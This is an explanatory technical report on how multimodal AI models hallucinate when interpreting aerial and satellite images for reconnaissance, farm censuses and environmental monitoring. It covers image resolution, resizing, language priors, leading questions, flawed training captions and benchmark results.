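# Hallucination risks of multimodal AI in aerial and satellite reconnaissance, farm counts and environmental monitoring

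## How multimodal models read overhead images, and what the three uses require

Remote sensing is the observation of the ground from aircraft, drones or satellites. For most of its history, human analysts or purpose-built software interpreted the images. Researchers and companies now also use multimodal models, AI models that take an image and a question in ordinary language and answer in text. A user can ask such a model how many aircraft stand on an apron, or whether a forest shows signs of logging, without writing any software. (Specialists also apply the word "multimodal" to data from several sensors, for which "multi-sensor" is clearer.)

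These models sometimes describe things that the image does not show, an error researchers call hallucination. In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this error in models for overhead imagery. In one of their examples, a model mistook a railway station for a large industrial complex. They warned that misreadings of whole scenes limit the use of these models in high-altitude reconnaissance, agricultural resource censuses and ecological assessment. How much damage a misreading does depends on what the model is used for and how much the image could have shown.

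### What an overhead image can show

An overhead image is a grid of pixels, each of which summarises a patch of ground. Penn State's course text *Resolution* defines ground sample distance as the nominal length of one side of a square pixel in ground units. *From Pixels to Prose* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models for remote sensing, says this distance ranges from under a metre to kilometres. A car 4.5 metres long covers about fifteen pixels lengthwise at a ground sample distance of 0.31 metres. At 10 metres, it covers less than half a pixel lengthwise, and its brightness blends with that of the surrounding road.

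A panchromatic image has a single band, which software generally displays in shades of grey, as the Polar Geospatial Center's *Introduction to Satellite Imagery* explains. Panchromatic sensors tend to give the finest detail. The mapping-software company Esri lists the commercial satellite WorldView-3 at 0.31 metres in panchromatic and 1.24 metres in its visible and near-infrared bands. A panchromatic image can show the outline of a barn but not whether its roof is red or green. A model therefore has to rely on texture instead of colour, which can lead to errors. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model described a panchromatic image as a colour image, then reported ten buildings in a corner that held farmland.

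A colour image combines red, green and blue bands, so it looks much as the scene would to a person overhead. It shows the difference between a green field and a ploughed one, but it is a poor guide to whether a green sports pitch is grass or plastic, because living vegetation stands out most clearly in the near-infrared, which the eye cannot see.

Multispectral images add such bands. The Sentinel-2 satellites record thirteen of them and together cover the Earth's land surfaces every five days, according to the US Geological Survey. Their shortwave infrared bands help estimate moisture in soil and plants, so a Sentinel-2 image can show a crop drying out. Its finest pixels are 10 metres wide, which is too coarse to show a single cow.

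Radar sends out pulses of energy and records what comes back, as NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* explains. It needs no daylight, and at typical frequencies it works through cloud, which is why the US ocean and weather agency NOAA counts it as an all-weather instrument. Radar can therefore map a flood under a storm. But it records no colour, and its pictures are easy to misread. The Alaska Satellite Facility's *How do I interpret SAR images?* points out that mountains can appear to lean towards the sensor, and that calm water appears black, as do other smooth surfaces. A dark patch might therefore be a lake or tarmac.

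What a person can make out in an image depends on haze and contrast as well as pixel size. Imagery analysts therefore rate images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), according to the tasks each image would support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* defines the verbs used in those tasks. "Detect" means to find that something is present, "distinguish" means to determine that two detected objects are of different types, and "identify" means to name an object's type from detail in the image alone.

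IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) pairs each level with a ground resolved distance, roughly the smallest detail an observer can make out. This distance is usually larger than the ground sample distance because the detail spans more than one pixel. The table combines these distances with ratings from the guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Task | NIIRS rating | Ground resolved distance |
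|---|---|---|
| Detect forest clear-cutting of more than 100 acres | 1.7 | over 9 m |
| Distinguish cropland from pasture | 3.4 | 2.5–4.5 m |
| Detect a car | 3.7 | 2.5–4.5 m |
| Detect selective logging | 5.0 | 0.75–1.2 m |
| Detect cattle or horses in a pasture | 5.3 | 0.75–1.2 m |
| Identify a car as a sedan or a station wagon | 6 | 0.40–0.75 m |
| Identify large farm animals as horses or cows | 6.7 | 0.40–0.75 m |
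| Count the sheep or goats in a flock | 6.8 | 0.40–0.75 m |

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in rating mean little, according to the guide, but wider gaps matter. An image can be good enough to detect large animals in a field but too poor to tell cows from horses. A model that reports "forty cows" from such an image is making a claim the image doesn't support, even if the animals turn out to be cows.

### From single-task systems to fluent answers

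Earlier computer-vision systems each did one job. A classifier gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, such as "airport" or "farmland". An object detector draws boxes around objects of chosen types and scores each box. A mapper assigns every pixel to a class to produce a map. *Advancements in Vision–Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Xue, 2025) describes a later move from discriminative models, which choose among set outputs, to generative ones, which compose their output. In a typical multimodal model, an image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model combines these with the words of the question and writes an answer piece by piece.

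Multimodal models are more flexible than older classifiers. NAVI-Orbital, a program by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital, runs Google DeepMind's small Gemma 3 model aboard a satellite. Its developers say that giving the satellite a new thing to look for now takes only a new prompt instead of new onboard software. In tests on the ground, the system sorted 7,960 images into categories such as beach or residential area with 88.2% accuracy, according to ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, so it put roughly 940 in the wrong category. Older classifiers also do this kind of sorting, and a model can make many more kinds of errors when it describes images freely.

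A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels can mistake a railway station for a factory, but it cannot go on to describe rows of windows along the factory's sides, as the model in Zhou and colleagues' example did. A detector produces boxes that a person can check and scores that an operator can use to set a cut-off, while a plain sentence lacks both. A question can also mislead a multimodal model. Someone without expertise may ask where the ship is in an image that contains no ship. A ship detector can return no boxes, but a multimodal model has to reject the premise, and Zhou and colleagues note that these models lean towards positive answers.

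### From the sensor to a decision

An official wants to check a panchromatic satellite image of a rural district for new buildings. The sensor measures the light from each patch of ground and stores it as a number, from 0 to 255 in an 8-bit image. Preprocessing software then removes atmospheric effects and corrects distortions from the camera's tilt and the terrain, so that positions match a map. (A radar image may also need filtering for speckle, the grain typical of radar.) The software may stretch the contrast, and it crops or shrinks the scene to a size the model accepts. The capture date, sensor type and ground sample distance can be lost at this point unless someone passes them along.

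The model receives an image and a question and answers that ten buildings stand in the lower right corner. The official reads the answer, perhaps without opening the image, and sends an inspector or adds ten to a tally. The official cannot tell from the answer that the model mistook the texture of a grey field for roofs.

Some organisations rely more on analysts to interpret images. At the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), computer vision runs on images first and helps analysts choose which ones to look at, and the analysts then work out what the images mean. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described this process in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The agency feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems, which should improve later analysis but would presumably also feed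 back any mistakes the analysts missed.

### What counts as a hallucination

Zhou and colleagues define hallucinations as generated responses that are inconsistent with the given image. A slightly wider definition is more useful to anyone who has to act on the answer. Under this definition, a hallucination is a statement in a model's answer or reasoning that the input image contradicts or does not support. The comparison is with the image rather than with the state of the world.

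A model describing a farm hallucinates if it reports a silo where the image shows bare field. If it reports a barn that is visible in the image but that the farmer tore down last spring, the description is faithful and the image is out of date. A better model would make the same mistake, so correcting it requires a newer image. No image shows who owns the barn. That is a limit of imagery, and the model hallucinates only if it names an owner as though the image showed one.

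Hallucinations are harder to distinguish from ordinary wrong labels. When a crop mapper selects wheat instead of barley from its list because the two crops look alike in the sensor data, most specialists would call the error a misclassification. The same error may count as a hallucination if a multimodal model writes "wheat" about the field, since the taxonomy in *RSHallu* covers incorrect object categories as well as invented objects. The name makes no difference to a farm total, but it matters when two studies report hallucination rates and only one counts confusions between similar things.

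### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision is the share of a system's reports that are true, and recall is the share of real cases that it reports. A false positive is a report of something that isn't there, and a false negative is a real case that the system missed. Map makers call these commission errors and omission errors. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are in the area searched.

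In the invented example below, one model searches for barns in two districts, each divided into 10,000 image tiles with at most one barn per tile. In both districts, it finds 90% of the barns and wrongly reports a barn in 5% of the empty tiles.

| | District with 100 barns | District with 5,000 barns |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 4,500 |
| False negatives | 10 | 500 |
| False positives | 495 | 250 |
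| True negatives | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |

The model is equally good in both districts, but most of its reports in the first are false because a small error rate applies to a very large number of empty tiles. Precision measured on a test set full of barns is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search for something rare.

### What each use requires

Reconnaissance requires the model to identify a particular site correctly, because good average accuracy across a region doesn't help the people at a site it misread. If the objects in the first district were missile launchers instead of barns, someone acting on a randomly chosen report would be wrong about five times in six.

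A farm census needs an unbiased total, so individual mistakes matter less as long as they cancel out. A model that reports forty barns that don't exist and misses forty that do gets the total right but many locations wrong, which is acceptable for a national statistic but useless for targeting. Errors that lean one way bias the total. In the example, the model reports 585 barns in the first district, nearly six times the true number, and 4,750 in the second, 5% too few, so no single correction factor can fix both totals.

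Environmental monitoring has to measure change over time accurately, so a model's consistency between dates matters as much as its accuracy on either date. A model that mistakes an unchanged wetland for forest every year gets the forest area wrong but still correctly reports no change. If it makes the mistake in only one of two years, perhaps because the second image came from a different sensor or season, the record shows clearing or regrowth that never happened.

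### Documented use today

Public evidence of language models in operational use is strongest in reconnaissance. The US military's Maven system grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven now combines satellite imagery with other intelligence, and users can work with it in natural language through a language model.

In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, that model was at first Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays press reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority. By June, the Pentagon's AI chief had stated under oath that Maven was using xAI's Grok, as AFP reported in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. O'Connor (2026),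 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000.

NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* lists satellite imagery and drone footage among more than 150 feeds into the targeting system, which includes a language model. These accounts do not establish that the language model interprets the images. It may only summarise what detectors and analysts have recorded, in which case its errors would be errors in handling text.

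Much of the documented AI work on overhead images for the NGA is older computer vision or something close to it. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reports a contract to find aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in satellite images within hours of capture. Maxar, now called Vantor, also won a contract under the NGA's Luno programme to detect changes in land cover from optical and radar images, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says* reports that, as of May 2026, 85 to 90 percent of the Luno contracts awarded used computer vision, machine learning or some other form of AI, according to an NGA official. The figure does not show how many used multimodal models.

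There is much less evidence for farm censuses. Zhou and colleagues name the use as a scenario but document no deployment. The ground tests of NAVI-Orbital included agricultural zones among their categories, but recognising farmland in a picture is a much simpler task than counting herds. In an established agricultural example from the Polar Geospatial Center, farmers and consultants in Texas used multispectral images from aircraft to plan crop management, without a language model.

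Scientists have also long used conventional methods for environmental monitoring. They have measured global forest gain and loss from satellite data and mapped mangroves in the Mekong Delta by matching land cover types to ranges of wavelengths. Sun and colleagues list environmental monitoring among the applications of multimodal models and describe research systems such as ChangeCLIP, which uses a joint representation of images and language to find differences between satellite images. Loft Orbital's marketing manager told ScienceAlert that the model on the company's satellite can detect signs of flooding and wildfire. By July 2026 the system had made two live captures in orbit.

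## How a model comes to describe what is not in the image

A false description can begin before the model processes an image at all, because the software around the model usually shrinks large images first.

### Detail lost to resizing

A satellite image 10,000 pixels wide at 0.3 metres per pixel covers three kilometres of ground. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is 15 pixels long in this image and covers about 90 pixels in area. If software shrinks the image to a width of 1,000 pixels, each pixel spans 3 metres, and the car is 1.5 pixels long and covers less than one pixel in area. A model given the smaller image can still describe the car, even though the image no longer shows its shape.

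A width of 1,000 pixels is realistic for older specialist models. *UHR-BAT* (2026), a paper on compressing very large images for a model, notes that earlier remote-sensing models typically handled images smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Current general-purpose models accept larger images but still have limits. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) works out these limits for services from four vendors. Most are in tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. An image token usually represents a small square of pixels. The table applies the limits to the example, assuming a square image.

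| Model and setting | What happens to a 10,000 × 10,000 image | Length of the 15-pixel car |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Shrinks to about 1,930 pixels a side | About 3 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | Shrinks to roughly 2,300–2,600 pixels a side (estimate) | 3.5 to 4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | The service rejects it | No answer |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | Shrinks to about 1,600 pixels a side | About 2.4 pixels |
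| Qwen3.8-27B | Shrinks to about 4,100 pixels a side | About 6 pixels |

A rejected image produces an error message, which is inconvenient but can't mislead anyone. When the image is shrunk instead, the model answers from the reduced copy, and a user who doesn't know the resizing rule can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the shrinking.

Vohra and Xu measured the effect by printing five-character codes on plain grey backgrounds of different sizes and finding the smallest letters each model could read half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels tall on a background 1,024 pixels wide, and 12 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. To check that shrinking was the cause, they also ran two Claude models under an older limit, which leaves an image with 1.74 times fewer pixels per side. If shrinking explained everything, the smallest readable letters should have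 been 1.74 times taller. The ratios were 1.73 and 1.78 on the largest background but only about 1.55 on the next size down, so shrinking explains most of the loss but perhaps not all of it. The codes were black on white with a red ring around them, so a grey car on a grey road probably needs more pixels than these letters did.

One way to keep the detail is to cut the image into overlapping tiles and send them along with a small overview. With a three-by-three grid, the car in the example would reach Claude about eight pixels long instead of three. But tiles often break up the wider context, as *UHR-BAT* points out. A runway that crosses three tiles might look like three stretches of road.

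Another approach is a two-step zoom. The model names the region it needs from a small overview, and software then cuts that region from the original at full detail. *ZoomEarth* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this on images 4,000 to 5,000 pixels wide, starting from an overview of only 512 pixels. The weakness is in the first step, because the model has to choose where to look using an overview in which the object may no longer be visible. The paper reports that models often chose regions that didn't overlap the correct one at all.

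Some specialist models instead discard or merge tokens that seem redundant, such as those for open water. *AdaGEM* (2026), which proposes such a method, warns that choosing tokens by apparent relevance can lose fine structure and the surroundings needed to interpret a place.

### "Cannot find" and "cannot see clearly"

Even when enough detail survives, the model has to use the right part of it. As a multimodal model produces each word, it gives different weights, known as attention, to different patches of the image. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the hallucination benchmark RSHBench, uses these weights to describe two failures. In "cannot find", the question depends on a small area of a large scene, and the attention spreads across the image or settles on irrelevant places. In "cannot see clearly", the attention covers the right area,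 but the object there is too small or too ambiguous to recognise.

Suppose someone asks a model about the colour of a boat at a jetty in a harbour three kilometres across. A sharper picture of the container yard won't help if the model is attending to the yard instead of the jetty. If it is attending to the jetty but the boat is two pixels long, a close-up from the original image might show the colour. Two of the paper's examples look similar. GeoZero, a remote-sensing model, placed a sports court in the lower left of an image when it was in the lower right. LLaVA-OV, a general-purpose model, described an athletics ground near a shoreline as white and green when it was brown and green.

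The team also tested a remedy with one stage to find the region and another to inspect it. Each stage improved accuracy on its own, and using both improved it most, which suggests that both failures are common. The team acknowledges that attention can be an unreliable guide in highly ambiguous scenes, so it may be difficult to tell which type of failure a particular error is.

### How an early error spreads

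Each piece of text a model writes depends on both the image and what the model has already written. An early false statement therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which VHM, a remote-sensing model, answered a question about a bridge when the image contained none. Its answer began with "Yes" and went on to describe the number and location of the bridges. When the researchers adjusted how the model chose its words, its answer to the same question about the same image began with "I", and it correctly judged that there was no bridge. The adjustment may also have affected later words, so the example doesn't prove that the first word alone was responsible, but it is consistent with a model building on its own text.

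RSHBench tests for the same effect on a larger scale. Liu, Zhang and colleagues required each model to write out its reasoning before its answer, then had three AI judges label the errors. Factual hallucinations concern objects, their attributes or their positions. Logical hallucinations include invalid reasoning, unfounded causal claims, contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, and "semantic over-attribution", or assigning a role or function that the image can't establish, such as calling a long shed a barracks.

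Invalid reasoning tended to occur alongside errors about objects and attributes, and the team takes this as a sign that visual mistakes lead to mistakes in reasoning. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark counts using incorrect premises as invalid reasoning. A model that mistakes a shed for a barracks and reasons from there could receive both labels for one mistake.

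In the benchmark, models often hallucinated, but their reasoning rarely contradicted their answers. A coherent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right, because both are often based on the same misreading of the image.

### How expectation fills the gap

When the visual evidence is weak, a model can rely on what usually appears together in its training data. Researchers call this a language prior. Text about airports often mentions aircraft, and text about harbours often mentions ships, so a model that recognises an airport may describe aircraft even if the image shows none.

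Betting odds can illustrate how prior expectations combine with the evidence in an image. Suppose nine out of ten airports in a collection of images have aircraft on the apron, so the odds of aircraft at the next airport are 9 to 1. The next image is blurred and the apron looks empty. A view like that is three times as likely when there are no aircraft as when there are some. Dividing 9 by 3 leaves odds of 3 to 1 in favour, or a 75% chance that aircraft are there. If the image were sharp, an empty-looking apron might be 100 times as likely without aircraft as with them, and the chance would fall to about 8%.

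Multimodal models don't necessarily do this calculation, but the analogy shows why resizing and expectation are worse together than separately. The blurrier the image, the more the answer depends on the prior. Using a prior can be sensible, for example to guess that aircraft are probably there, given what airports are like. But a model hallucinates when it writes that aircraft are standing on the apron, as though the image showed them.

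Models do not always invent an answer when detail is missing. In the eye test, the seven models that Vohra and Xu tested rarely claimed to have read a code that was far too small. The results were different for questions about small objects in real photographs, some of them aerial or satellite images. When the detail had disappeared, the Claude and Gemini models said about half the time that they couldn't tell. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and the Claude models in 5% to 9%.

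The results of the two tests may differ because a model has no basis for guessing a random code, while it can think of many plausible answers about a photograph of a car park. The photograph questions were also multiple choice, which may have encouraged guessing. The gap between Claude and Gemini shows that models can respond very differently when the same kind of evidence is missing.

### Questions that assume the answer

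The wording of a question can add to the expectation. A model that answers "Where is the ship?" as asked when there is no ship has to invent a position. Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of misleading question, which ask about objects that aren't present, interactions that aren't happening, or colours, positions, numbers and shapes that don't match the image.

Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes models' bias towards "yes" answers to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions. Most fine-tuning examples contain questions about things that are in the image. A model can learn from them that a question about a ship usually comes with a picture of a ship, and so start to treat the question itself as evidence that a ship is present.

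In one of the team's examples, a model answered that the ship in an image was moving fast and cited its wake as evidence, although the image did not support this. A second model, which the researchers had trained to detect hallucinations, did not flag the answer as one. They suggest that the question may have misled this model as well. In another experiment, they added a warning that the question might mention things that weren't in the image, and all three models they tested hallucinated less overall. The images hadn't changed, so at least some of the errors came from how the models handled the question.

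Neutral wording doesn't remove the problem. The model that reported ten buildings on farmland had been asked what was in the lower right corner.

A model can also produce the wrong answer after favouring the right one partway through its calculations. It processes an input in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at any given layer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the correct answer, "No", had a high probability in layers 19, 20 and 29 to 31, but "Yes" had a higher probability at the final layer. The model apparently had the information it needed, so a sharper image might not have helped.

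In the team's tests, correcting the output with layers 29 to 31 reduced hallucinations in the two models they examined, while using layers 21 to 28 increased them. The researchers attribute the increase to those middle layers relying more on language patterns than on visual information. Earlier research that the team cites suggests a more orderly pattern, in which early layers handle the image and later ones drift towards language. Training doesn't prepare intermediate layers to produce finished words, so their word predictions are only a rough guide to what the model has recognised.

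### Five kinds of false statement

Zhou and colleagues sort the resulting errors into five categories, two for the image as a whole and three for objects in it. All the examples in the table come from their study.

| Level | Category | What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image attributes | Sensor type or resolution | Calling a panchromatic image a colour image |
| Image | Image scenes | The kind of place or land use | Calling a railway station an industrial complex |
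| Object | Object existence | Whether an object is there, or what type it is | Reporting a bridge where there is none |
| Object | Object attributes | Colour, shape, position and similar properties | Giving the wrong colour for a car |
| Object | Object relations | Relative position, or comparisons of size | Misplacing grassland in relation to buildings |

Research on ordinary photographs mostly deals with errors about objects. Errors about the image itself, such as its sensor type or resolution, matter more in remote sensing because overhead images vary widely in both, whereas most ordinary photographs are in colour and vary much less in resolution. Some general-purpose models that did well on other parts of the team's tests did poorly on questions about image attributes.

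An error about the image as a whole can also lead to errors about the objects in it. In the farmland case, Zhou and colleagues argue that the model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one, so it couldn't apply the right knowledge to the fields and reported them as buildings. That is plausible, since plough lines and crop rows in grey can resemble roofs to a model that associates fields with green or brown. But the model gave the two answers to separate questions, and both errors could have resulted from it extracting too little information from the image.

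Mistakes about resolution lead to mistakes about size. An object 15 pixels long is a 4.5-metre car at 0.3 metres per pixel and a 150-metre ship at 10 metres per pixel. Even a careful user can easily give the wrong resolution if software resizes the image. If the user tells the model that each pixel covers 0.3 metres, but the software has shrunk the image to a tenth of its original width and height, the car is only 1.5 pixels long and would measure 45 centimetres.

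The categories differ between studies. Zhou and colleagues treat an object's position as an attribute and its position relative to other objects as a relation, while RSHBench counts errors in either as spatial errors. Two studies can therefore find the same mistakes in a model's output but report different rates for each type.

### False captions in the training data

Models learn many of their expectations from captions, and in remote sensing, other models have written a large share of those captions. Satellite images don't come with descriptions, and paying experts to write hundreds of thousands is expensive. *Sentinel2Cap* (2026), which presents a set of captions written by people, describes several collections that used automatic or partly automatic methods. For SARLANG-1M, a collection of radar images, vision-language models generated captions from radar and colour images together. Such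 a caption could mention something visible only in the colour image, which would teach a model to report it in radar images that don't show it.

Anderson, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to caption 83,412 satellite images for a dataset called fMoW-mm. They gave the model each image along with its location, its ground sample distance, a label for its main subject and a matching map. The model often named landmarks that weren't there. To measure this, the team calculated a false discovery rate from the proper nouns in each caption:

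false discovery rate = 1 − (names that match the map data ÷ all names in the caption)

A caption with five names, four of which match the map, scores 20%, the share of names that do not match. The measure is easy to automate but narrow. A caption that describes three nonexistent warehouses without naming them scores zero, while a real landmark counts as false if it is missing from the map.

Maps with higher resolution produced fewer false names, probably because the model could read the labels better. Adding labels increased false names, and street names increased them more than landmark names did. The researchers suspect that street names are harder to read because they run at an angle. Maps without labels had the lowest rate of false names, but their captions were often vague, so the team chose maps that showed only landmark names.

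Combining the model's answers to several prompts was meant to remove false details, but it made little difference. When the model repeats a mistake across answers, the repetition can look like agreement, and the mistake can end up in the final caption.

A caption written using a map can correctly name a hospital even though nothing in the satellite image shows the name. The false discovery rate does not count this as an error, but a model that later trains on the image and caption without the map may learn to name buildings it has no way to identify.

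In *Beyond the Visible*, Marimo, Blumenstiel and colleagues (2025) used a smaller multimodal model to generate about a million captions for Sentinel-2 images. Without place names, the model labelled most universities as Harvard or Berkeley, a clear example of a language prior. The team added place names to prevent this, but other errors remained, including land in images of open ocean and wrong counts and lengths. Experts reviewed about 1,300 captions and found two thirds free of hallucinations. If the rest of the collection is similar, more than 300,000 captions contain at least one false detail.

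The effect on models that learn from such captions is uncertain. Marimo and colleagues trained a model on their captions, and it matched images to labels better than the competing models they tested. They argue that a model can learn from the correct parts of a caption. Scattered errors may largely cancel out over a million examples, but a model is more likely to learn to expect errors that always lean the same way, like the Harvards and Berkeleys. Marimo and colleagues' model only matches images with text, so its results don't show whether a model that writes descriptions would repeat the false details. Anderson and colleagues tested their dataset on object detection, which leaves the same question open.

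Human checking can remove many of these errors, but it is laborious. Liu, Fu and colleagues judged that GPT hallucinated too severely on very large images to label them automatically, so people first marked the objects and regions by hand. GPT-4o then generated about 40,000 questions and answers, and people kept and refined 13,000 of them, selecting partly for quality and partly to balance the answers. Without that work, errors can persist even in data meant to reduce hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues generated 30,000 questions and answers for such a dataset and filtered them automatically or by simple rules. When they checked 100 at random, 14 of the answers were wrong.

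## How often models misread overhead images

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to ask a model whether an object is in an image and compare its answer with a list of what the image contains. *DDFAV* (Li, Zhang and Qu, 2025) introduces RSPOPE, a test of this kind for overhead images. It covers 29 kinds of object and has more questions for busier images. An easy image, with at most five objects, has six questions, and a hard one, with more than eleven, has ten.

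The researchers picked some of the absent objects at random, some because they are common across the dataset, and some because they usually appear alongside objects that are in the image. In the third case, a model might be asked about a harbour in an image with ships but no harbour, which catches models that rely on what usually appears together.

Li and colleagues' main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored highest on the easy images, at 82% to 92%. The smaller version of MiniGPT-4, another general-purpose model, answered "yes" to between 89% and 94% of the questions about medium images and still scored 64% to 67%. If half the correct answers were "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would also score 67%, so a model that makes almost no use of the image can get an F1 score in the sixties. GeoChat, a remote-sensing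 model, recognised up to 98.5% of the objects present in hard images but ranked only fourth on F1 there, because it also reported many objects that were absent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that RSPOPE can't detect a wrong colour, position or count. Later tests cover more kinds of error, but someone has to judge the answers.

### What experts found

Zhou and colleagues built RSHalluEval, a benchmark of 2,023 questions with reference answers. Three experts wrote 1,080 of the questions, including many misleading ones and many with negative answers. The rest came from an existing expert-labelled set. Experts then scored 300 randomly chosen answers from each of seven models.

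An answer scored 1 if it was free of hallucinations, 0 if it clearly contained one, and 0.5 if the experts couldn't tell. They couldn't tell when an answer differed from the reference but the image was too coarse to show whether it was false. The average score is the hallucination-free rate. For 300 answers, a rate of 69% means 207 points, which could come from 207 clean answers and 93 with hallucinations, or from 180 clean answers, 54 doubtful ones and 66 with hallucinations.

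The table shows the experts' hallucination-free rates in percent, so higher is better.

| Model | Type | Image attributes | Image scenes | Object existence | Object attributes | Object relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | General | 17 | 82 | 87 | 52 | 75 | 69.0 |
| VHM | Remote sensing | 91 | 81 | 75 | 49 | 80 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | General | 61 | 79 | 74 | 57 | 68 | 67.8 |
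| LHRS-Bot-Nova | Remote sensing | 73 | 87 | 79 | 49 | 54 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General | 38 | 85 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 53.2 |
| GeoChat | Remote sensing | 75 | 55 | 42 | 38 | 48 | 44.2 |
| LHRS-Bot | Remote sensing | 17 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 42 | 36.3 |

With 300 answers per model, chance can shift an overall rate by about five points either way, so the top four models are effectively tied. They differ much more by type of error. mPLUG-Owl3 has the best rate both overall and on whether objects exist, but it shares last place on image attributes such as sensor type and resolution, where VHM is far ahead. No model does well on object attributes such as colour and shape, where the best rate is 57%.

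The rates for single types of error come from small samples. Zhou and colleagues' published figures imply that only 144 of the 2,023 questions concern image attributes, so a random draw of 300 would include about 21 of them. The gap between mPLUG-Owl3 and VHM is probably real, though, because an AI checker that scored all 144 questions gave mPLUG-Owl3 28% and VHM 90%.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of questions. By the same arithmetic, 859 questions are about whether objects exist, which favours mPLUG-Owl3. If all five types counted equally, VHM would lead with 75% and mPLUG-Owl3 would fall to fourth with 62%. Someone who works mainly with panchromatic images would have good reason to prefer VHM, even though it is second in the published ranking.

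### Errors in reasoning

Liu and colleagues used RSHBench, a benchmark of 371 image-question pairs, to check models' written reasoning as well as their answers. They took the pairs from four existing test sets, with quotas for topics such as colour, quantity and position. They instructed each model to reason only from what was visible in the image, not to guess, and to say when the image wasn't enough to answer the question.

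The three AI judges were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. An output counted as hallucinated if at least two of them found something in it that the image didn't support. The table shows the share of outputs with each kind of error.

| Model | Any hallucination | Factual | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.4% | 46.9% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.7% | 46.9% | 27.0% |
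| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 48.8% | 29.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 49.6% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| GeoZero | 49.9% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52.0% | 51.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 55.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.2% | 61.2% | 34.8% |

The models hallucinated in about half of their outputs despite the instruction not to guess. Logical errors almost always occurred alongside factual errors, and fewer than 1% of outputs contained only logical errors. False claims about objects appeared in 26% to 44% of outputs, false attributes in 21% to 34%, and false positions in 9% to 16%.

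LLaVA-1.5 is much older than GPT-4o and generally much weaker, yet it hallucinated in only one more output out of 371. One reason is that the benchmark doesn't measure general ability. It doesn't count every wrong answer as a hallucination, and a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Qwen3-VL-4B had the highest hallucination rate, but its average accuracy across three other benchmarks was 43%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 34% for LLaVA-1.5.

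Output length may also matter, because a single false statement marks the whole output as hallucinated. If every statement has a 5% chance of being false, an output with three statements has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with twelve has a 46% chance. This would give a lower rate to whichever model wrote less, but the published rates don't show whether that was LLaVA-1.5.

A more likely explanation is that neither model could see enough detail. On LHRS-Bench, one of the test sets behind RSHBench, GPT-4o scored 66% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 47%. On two others, which use large images, GPT-4o scored 26% to LLaVA-1.5's 25% (LRS-VQA) and 28% to its 29% (the remote-sensing part of MME-RealWorld). GPT-4o's greater knowledge helps little if the object is too small for either model to make out.

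LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o tied overall, but the three judges' ratings differed. Gemini 3 Pro found hallucinations in 67% of LLaVA-1.5's outputs and 46% of GPT-4o's. The other two judges rated LLaVA-1.5 slightly better, and the majority vote decided the result.

### Whether AI judges are reliable

Two judges can agree often by chance, particularly if about half of all outputs contain a hallucination. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

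kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues compared each judge with the other two, using only the outputs on which those two agreed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.57, Qwen3-Max 0.81 and GPT-5.2 0.86. The excluded outputs are probably the hardest cases, so the scores may well be too high, although the team calls the method conservative.

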